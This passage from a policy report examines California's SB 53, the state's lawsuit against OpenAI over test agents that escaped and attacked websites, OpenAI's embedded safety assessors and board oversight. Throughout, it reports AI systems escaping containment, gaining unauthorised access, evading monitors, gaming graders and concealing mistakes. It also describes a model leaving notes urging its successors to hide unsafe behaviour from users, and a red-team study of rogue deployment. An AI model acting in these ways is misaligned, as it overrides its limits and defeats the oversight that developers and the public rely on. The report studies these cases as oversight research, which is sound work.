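3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers some familiar AI harms much better than others:

| Harm | Does the definition cover it? |
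|---|---|
| A biological attack | Yes, if a model could give expert-level help with an attack of that size |
| A model escaping control | Yes, if the escape could lead to casualties or damage on that scale |
| Mass manipulation | Only in unusual cases, such as a vast fraud that a model runs by itself |
| A user's mental-health crisis | No |

For biological attacks, the law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so rival companies' models don't count as existing sources. This avoids the "risk creep" that a moving baseline like Meta's allows.

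The cyber part covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack might fall outside the definition. Most companies' frameworks cover this kind of misuse, so on this point the law requires less than those companies already promise.

The definition mostly excludes mass manipulation. When people use a chatbot to sway an election, they are directing the model, and the harm isn't deaths, injuries or lost property. There are exceptions. A model that ran an investment fraud by itself could be committing theft by false pretences, and a model that persuaded an employee to copy its weights to another computer would be evading control.

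A mental-health crisis meets no part of the law's test. The harm happens to one person at a time, in separate conversations, so the total number of victims doesn't matter under the test. The law's list of crimes also doesn't include encouraging suicide.

States have pursued these harms under other laws. At least eight had sued OpenAI by November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In one of these suits, the Florida Attorney General alleges that the company ignored repeated warnings from experts, including its own, and falsely assured users that the product was safe. In response to the lawsuits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

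The same definition limits SB 53's whistleblower protection. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations of the law, and can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger if it results from a catastrophic risk. Someone worried that users were becoming dependent on a chatbot would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

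The legislature expected parts of SB 53 to become outdated quickly. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. The law doesn't require the same review for its definition of catastrophic risk, so nobody has a regular duty to consider whether the list of harms is still right.

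### The incentive to promise less

A company can be penalized for breaking its framework, which gives it a reason to promise less in it. Suppose one developer promises to monitor every AI agent it tests, while another promises monitoring "where appropriate". Both run a test without monitoring, and the agents escape. The first has plainly broken its framework, but the second can argue that monitoring hadn't seemed appropriate, even though it took the same risk.

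The same reasoning applies to the list of risks. If a company adds a category that the law doesn't require, such as manipulation, it takes on commitments it might fail to meet and gains no legal protection. SB 53's ban on misleading statements has a similar effect, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early example of this kind of claim. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project argued OpenAI had broken commitments that were now legally binding under California law. OpenAI's defence relied on its condition about long-range autonomy. A condition like that helps a company answer its critics even when the framework is voluntary. If the framework is enforceable, the condition could also help the company win in court, so its lawyers have more reason to include one.

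It's hard to tell how strong this incentive is. Companies were already loosening their frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law isn't necessarily the cause of later changes. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Bad publicity and the prospect of an investigation probably matter more, and both are worse for a company that has broken a clear promise.

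### The definition as a minimum

A defender of SB 53 can reply that the law limits what companies can write. A framework has to include thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the law defines "catastrophic risk". A company that publishes a framework without these thresholds has broken the law, even if it follows its framework faithfully.

This minimum could change some companies' lists considerably. To comply with SB 53, Meta would have to add nuclear and radiological weapons and models that evade control to its December 2025 list, or argue convincingly that its models pose no foreseeable and material risk of those kinds. OpenAI could remove persuasion from its framework and still meet the minimum, but it couldn't remove biological weapons.

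OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the law's casualty and damage figures, which is some evidence that the definition influences what companies write. But the framework has no specific tier for nuclear or radiological threats, so the law's minimum may lead a company to list a risk without setting a usable threshold for it.

The reply holds for the dangers the legislature named. But SB 53 sets no minimum for manipulation or harm to users' mental health, so nothing in the law counters the incentive to promise less in those areas.

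### Carnegie's assessment of the first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53 published by the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, a little over a year after the law passed, says the law is meant to solve an "evidence dilemma". If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and on government bodies to check their claims.

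The case for doing this has become stronger since the law passed. Ziosi and her co-writers point out that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which had been largely hypothetical dangers. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and propose that California do more in several areas:

- strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate models
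- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely and may then advance very quickly.

The proposal on incidents would address the doubt over whether companies have to report a breach like July's. The proposal on self-improvement goes beyond SB 53's current definition of catastrophic risk, which covers three things a model might do. Automating AI research isn't one of them, so a company has to assess it only where it could lead to one of the three, for example by producing a model that evades control.

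Carnegie's report also raises the question of how detailed a framework should be. The answer strongly affects the incentive to promise less, because if the state accepts vague frameworks, companies that write detailed ones will be easier to sue. The attorney general could discourage vague frameworks by taking action against one that is too vague to comply with the law.

SB 53 gives the state less power to verify than the phrase "trust but verify" suggests. The state can review incident reports and sue, but the law creates no inspectors and requires no audits. After finishing their work on the report, three of its contributors moved to organisations with an interest in these choices. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

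### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied mainly on older laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation oversees. Its caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). An unlawful practice can include a breach of another statute, so the caption alone doesn't rule out an argument based on SB 53.

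The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says OpenAI assured the public that testing was strictly controlled while deliberately leaving out or removing protections used in its released models. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, including the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework, according to the AI-assisted report in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

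The California Attorney General's complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state told the court that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But IBTimes UK notes that these are cases reported by the company, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that they may vary a lot in seriousness. In one incident in the complaint, from June 2026, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

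The state also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR also reports an accusation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and hasn't identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, which supports his point but doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions or described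 them accurately.

The state's case is closer to a dispute about which stage of development OpenAI's safeguards covered. In the reported claims, the state does not accuse OpenAI of leaving a risk off its list. OpenAI already tracked cyberattacks as a category, and the complaint says it had been warning about AI-powered attacks for nearly a decade. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the filing also alleges "deficient safety procedures". That phrase could include a review that paid too little attention to research models, but the more specific allegations concern monitoring and containment.

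The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI told the public, in its frameworks or anywhere else, so other companies might react by promising less. For the nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and it could argue the same about a company that had never mentioned monitoring. If a court agrees, a narrow framework will protect companies less than they might expect.

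The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could also count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That evidence might show which dangers OpenAI's staff considered before the July tests. Myrow cautions that the public may learn much less if the case settles.

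California has a financial reason to be careful about penalizing AI companies. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, so enforcement depends on whether that official will act against companies that benefit the state. The current attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown that he will sue one of them, OpenAI.

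### New York's law and the role of auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works much like SB 53. Large developers publish their own safety frameworks and the state enforces them. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with SB 53's 15 days, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. Neither difference gives the state more say over which risks a company examines.

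Outside auditors could make these laws harder to evade, but whether they would broaden what safety reviews cover depends on what they are allowed to question. SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe how it uses third parties and disclose how far they were involved. The earlier draft would have required audits only from 2030, to give a young industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly analysis. Those auditors would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols, so they could have reported a company for skipping a test it had promised, but not for leaving manipulation tests out of its protocol.

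Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. If an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, the audit does not cover whether the framework lists the right risks. An auditor who also checks the framework against the statute can object if the company has left out a risk that the law names, but would have no legal basis for demanding tests for other risks.

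AB 1405, one of two other California bills that did not pass in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of independence. That would have made their findings easier to trust. But the bill left the scope of audits to other laws, so it would not have given auditors the authority to challenge a company's choice of risks.

SB 813 came closest to moving that choice outside the company. Under an early version, the attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models against standards the organisations wrote themselves. Applicants would have had to explain how they would deal with several severe risks, including "malign persuasion". An authorised organisation could therefore have refused to certify a developer that ignored manipulation. But certification would have been voluntary, and a developer could have chosen the organisation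 with the least demanding standards.

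## OpenAI's embedded assessors: who writes the outside evaluator's brief

Some companies have promised to let outsiders examine their safety work without waiting for a law to require it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with the same kind of access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that day. The industry calls these evaluators embedded assessors because they work inside the company and can use its systems, read its documents and talk to its staff.

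Companies used to call in outside evaluators mostly after training, close to a launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside teams used their own methods to assess a particular capability, and that for GPT-5 the subjects included long-range autonomy, deception and cyberattacks. Autonomy and deception are research categories in OpenAI's framework, so outsiders were already examining risks for which OpenAI had no threshold. But unlike an employee, who can ask a colleague, a tester who sees only the model can't tell which tests the company decided not to run.

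On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. In a post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", which is narrower than what Altman had promised. A control is a safeguard against a danger the company already knows about, so an auditor could test every control without checking whether the company had missed a danger.

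### The METR and Redwood pilot

OpenAI had already tried a small version of the idea. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that stayed in the building. These precautions address much of companies' worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival.

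The researchers found several new vulnerabilities that could have let AI agents avoid monitoring or get around security restrictions. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. If the summary doesn't mention a subject, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators never looked at it, looked and found nothing, or wrote something that OpenAI removed. METR and Redwood had been free to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations, and they said they expected more transparency in future.

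The separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much an outside review depends on the time it gets. Its three researchers had two days on site, later extended to a total of six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

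### The four agreements of November 2026

OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, the day California sued the company. The document announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research studies whether models work secretly against their developers. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

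The terms differ a good deal. The table combines the many terms quoted in thezvi, a newsletter by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, with details from Apollo and press reports. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Contact with staff | Duration or extent | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not because it is unfavourable |
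| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways OpenAI missed? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | OpenAI's description of the brief mentions none | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, but none about models used only inside OpenAI |
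| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Internal models and systems | Works inside OpenAI, mainly for its researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

Goodfire's work is the least like an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's protocols for the programme do cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

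### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) defines "subversion" as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. OpenAI had already seen similar behaviour during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

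Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The training claim shows why an assessor needs to be inside the company. Suppose a model is writing software and makes a mistake it can't fix. The automatic grader gives it a low reward if it reports the mistake and a high one if it hides the mistake well enough to fool the grader. After thousands of such tasks, the model has learned to conceal things, though nobody intended that. An outsider who tests only the finished model might see the concealment but not its cause. Apollo will get records of training runs, with the available reasoning and rewards, and can query checkpoints to see when a tendency appeared.

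A good result on the second claim would be weak evidence by itself, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI have found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. In other joint work, they found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what the user had asked for.

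Testing the claim about internal use avoids that problem, since Apollo will look at real work instead of a test. But OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance on the models and periods covered, so at best Apollo could conclude that it found no attempts in the records it saw. Apollo would also need to see more than the behaviour OpenAI's monitors had flagged, because otherwise it would be searching only among cases OpenAI had already caught.

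The fourth claim is the most likely to embarrass OpenAI, which has already disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour.

An advantage of claims like these is that they are specific enough to be proved wrong. In its guidance on third-party testing, OpenAI argues that the most useful reports specify the claim an evaluation was designed to test. The drawback is that Apollo's access depends on the claims, so it has no agreed right to evidence about a danger that none of the four covers.

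### What Apollo can publish

Apollo will write one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. In each, it will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. Apollo calls its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or compromise intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The three permitted reasons are broad, and a company could plausibly call almost any training record intellectual property. Apollo's right to describe what it couldn't assess is therefore valuable, because it lets Apollo reveal a refusal even though it can't force OpenAI to hand over a record.

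OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, even evidence that supports a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. METR and Redwood had no such right in the summer pilot, so OpenAI has improved its terms on this point.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is fairly sensible, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an attestation means the company vouches for the statement. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

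### The search for missing tests

METR and Transluce come closer than Apollo to asking what OpenAI has overlooked. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, but METR will set its own priorities, decide how to search the records, and choose which kinds of misaligned behaviour to look for. It can look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed.

OpenAI asked Transluce to examine the quality and coverage of its alignment tests. OpenAI's release tests had a gap in coverage in April 2025, when the company had a rule against sycophancy but no test for it. If OpenAI counted sycophancy as an alignment problem, an assessor with Transluce's brief could have found the gap by comparing the rules for the model's behaviour with the list of tests.

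The second stage of Transluce's work may be even more useful, because OpenAI and Transluce intend it to cover how test results inform decisions to release a model. Transluce could then find out whether a test can block a launch, which outsiders usually can't see.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This seriously limits what the public will learn from its work. If Transluce found that the alignment tests for such a model had missed something important, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

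### Whether any assessor can question the list of risks

As OpenAI and the assessors describe them, all four briefs concern misaligned models and the tests and monitors meant to catch such models, and none covers how OpenAI chooses its risk categories. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and that they complement its safety cases.

An assessor could therefore do excellent work under any of these agreements without asking why OpenAI dropped persuasion or has no published tier for manipulation in its European framework. Transluce has studied how chatbots respond to people in crisis, so it would be well placed to review OpenAI's mental-health tests, but its brief covers alignment tests. METR could report an unexpected kind of misbehaviour in the training run, but OpenAI would still decide whether to make it a new category with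 a threshold.

The narrow focus is understandable. Misaligned behaviour during training and testing had just caused OpenAI's worst known incident, in July, and outsiders could hardly study it without internal records. Some independent researchers would have started in a similar place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessments cover at least how a company monitors its internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and whether the company's models are aligned. That minimum doesn't include the choice of risk categories, although the paper treats scope as one of seven questions that every programme has to settle.

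OpenAI's coverage is fair but incomplete by GovAI's standard. All four assessors will study alignment. Apollo's last claim covers part of monitoring, and METR may later examine more of it. None of the four has a brief to assess agents' security controls and permissions, though the summer pilot found a weakness of that kind. GovAI also recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly. Apollo's two reports in four months would roughly match that pace, but only while the pilot lasts.

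Mowshowitz also points out that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. So the programme couldn't settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which critics said OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also complained that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio carried the NPR report as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

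The restriction on conversations matters most for finding omitted risks. Apollo can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. So an employee who isn't on the list and thinks the company is ignoring a danger could raise it with Apollo only with OpenAI's knowledge, which will deter some people. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and other cases support this. OpenAI's own testers sensed something wrong with GPT-4o before its tests detected a problem, and messages between Meta's employees showed how the company had overruled its safety staff.

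Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made a similar criticism. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised more.

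Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's stated reason for firing the three was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, they could discourage the remaining staff from speaking openly to an assessor. The three have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support their main point, because someone who has only approved contacts and selected records and can't use Slack doesn't have an employee's access.

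In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, with access to code and infrastructure ideally comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. It also wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called METR's role extremely narrow but considered the four collaborations a reasonable first step towards better ones.

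Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of an assessor's team and can set different terms for each organisation. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance in testing key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

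This defence has some merit. The agreements give outsiders training records and unreleased checkpoints, which few have ever seen, and no law required OpenAI to offer them. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse for the limits, because Altman had already named a standard in September and METR's proposal showed how an assessor would apply it.

### Anthropic and the Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic made the pledge first, but OpenAI seems to have been the first to act on it, according to TecnoAndroid. Earlier in 2026, though, Anthropic had let an outside red-teamer spend three weeks inside the company, with instructions to imagine that he was an evil version of Claude, its main model. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes his task as working out how such a model could start a "rogue deployment", running itself without permission, and avoid getting caught. Like Apollo's, his brief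 had one question, but he could look for any route the company had failed to block.

His exercise was part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI models could start a rogue deployment inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was improving.

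METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a particular model, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release schedules. This suits the problem better than a launch review, because a company's monitoring and working habits affect the danger as much as the model itself. Asking four companies the same question also makes it harder for one of them to omit an awkward subject unnoticed.

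METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version. The exercise covered only one danger, so a company could do well in it and still have no test for manipulation or emotional reliance.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and tokens, or free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that relies on voluntary invitations from companies still has a reason to avoid offending them. Neither the Frontier Risk Report nor OpenAI's programme removes that reason.

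### Scope limitations in financial auditing

Financial auditors have dealt with restricted access for much longer than AI evaluators have. An independent auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts as a whole are fairly presented. A scope limitation arises when something prevents the auditor from getting enough evidence for that opinion.

Suppose a retailer reports $40 million of goods in a warehouse and won't let the auditor in to count them. The auditor first looks for other evidence, such as delivery records. If there isn't enough, the international auditing standards leave two main possibilities:

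- If the possible error is material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. This means that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the matter the auditor couldn't check, which the report has to describe.
- If the possible error is both material and pervasive, so that it could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims an opinion, and has to explain why.

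When management imposes the limit, the auditor asks it to reconsider and, if it refuses, tells the board. In serious cases the auditor may resign. If management demands in advance a limit that would force the auditor to disclaim an opinion, the auditor should normally refuse the job.

Auditors have to disclose the limit because investors can't see the evidence. If the report omitted the warehouse, investors would assume that someone had counted the goods. Disclosure also gives management a reason to grant access, because a company that hides its stock from the auditor loses its clean opinion, and its lenders will ask why.

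### Applying the rule to the agreements

Apollo's terms follow this rule quite closely for its four claims. If OpenAI withholds a training record, Apollo can report that it couldn't assess the question, and can explain the effect of a redaction or a refusal to attest. But Apollo lacks the fixed vocabulary that accountants use, so readers will have to work out whether a missing record is a small exception or a reason to disregard the conclusion. Apollo could help by stating for each claim whether the evidence supports it, supports it with exceptions, or is too incomplete to judge it.

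The summer pilot would have failed the same test, since METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is also a scope limitation for the public. If Transluce's report covers only released models, Transluce should say so beside the main conclusion, because readers could otherwise assume a good result applies to everything OpenAI runs.

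The accounting rule helps less with risks that were never in the brief. An auditor can identify a scope limitation because auditing standards define the full job, and a client can't exclude its debts from the audit. OpenAI's assessors have no such definition. If their brief omits manipulation, they can complete every agreed task and have no limitation to report.

These agreements more closely resemble another accounting service, the "agreed-upon procedures" engagement. The client and the accountant agree on specific checks, and the accountant reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. A bank might want an accountant to confirm 50 of a company's invoices, and nobody would mistake the result for a verdict on the company's finances. Apollo's work goes further, because it will draw conclusions about its four claims. But the public could easily read a favourable report as a verdict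 on OpenAI's safety.

The simplest remedy would be for every assessor to list the main risks outside its brief and say who excluded them, which would reveal no secrets. OpenAI has already done part of this by admitting in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader study. Readers learn more about the limits of METR's work from that footnote than from the description of the brief.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and others, proposes a fuller remedy, which is to define the assessor's job independently of the company. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper also proposes four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.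 The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest requires continuous verification that could withstand an attempt by the company to deceive the auditor.

OpenAI's agreements are closer to the bottom of that scale. They last for weeks or months, cover selected models and training runs, and rely on the company to supply the right records. Brundage and his co-authors define an audit as verifying a company's claims and comparing its practices with an outside standard. The agreements mostly cover only the first part. Apollo will verify claims, but none of the four assessors has to make the comparison.

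For the list of risks, assessing a company against an outside standard matters more than verifying its own claims. An auditor who only verifies claims can't examine a risk the company makes no claims about, and OpenAI makes no checkable claim about persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. An auditor who applied the European code would have to ask about manipulation, because the code names it and requires measurable tiers. That auditor could report a missing tier as a failure even if every test OpenAI had chosen to run found no problems.

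## Board oversight: what directors were told and what they can demand

Outside assessors see only what a company agrees to show them, while its directors can ask for almost any record and dismiss the chief executive. But most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the managers they supervise, so their authority is of little use if those managers leave something out.

### The Deployment Safety Board

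In 2022 OpenAI and its biggest investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Despite its name, this was a panel that reviewed new models and was not part of OpenAI's board of directors. That year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the panel's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. After looking further, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the panel hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

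Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it in the meeting. That winter, according to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

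Toner and three other directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but he returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety. That finding is about the directors' motives and doesn't contradict Hagey's account of what Altman told them.

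When a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk went to trial in the spring of 2026, former directors testified that they had raised concerns about safety processes, Courthouse News reported. Discussing the review that Microsoft skipped, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said the model itself wasn't a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

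Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a separate episode under oath. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, and that she didn't believe he was telling the truth. Hagey had told much the same story about GPT-4 Turbo in her book, but this only weakly confirms the testimony because Murati may also have been Hagey's source.

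Altman defended his honesty in general terms, answering "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was trustworthy. He conceded that there had probably been times in his life when he hadn't told the truth (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose for profit, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the safety reviews.

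If Hagey is right, Toner could correct the claim about the three additions because she asked for proof of the panel's approvals. Those records wouldn't have exposed the India test, because a test that nobody submits for approval leaves no entry. To find it, the directors would have needed a second list, compiled by someone else, of every place where a model was in use. They could then have checked that list for models the panel had never approved. Auditors similarly compare a company's deliveries with its invoices.

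### The Safety and Security Committee's legal powers

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when it became an independent committee that could delay a launch. Its members then were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman and stayed on the board; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

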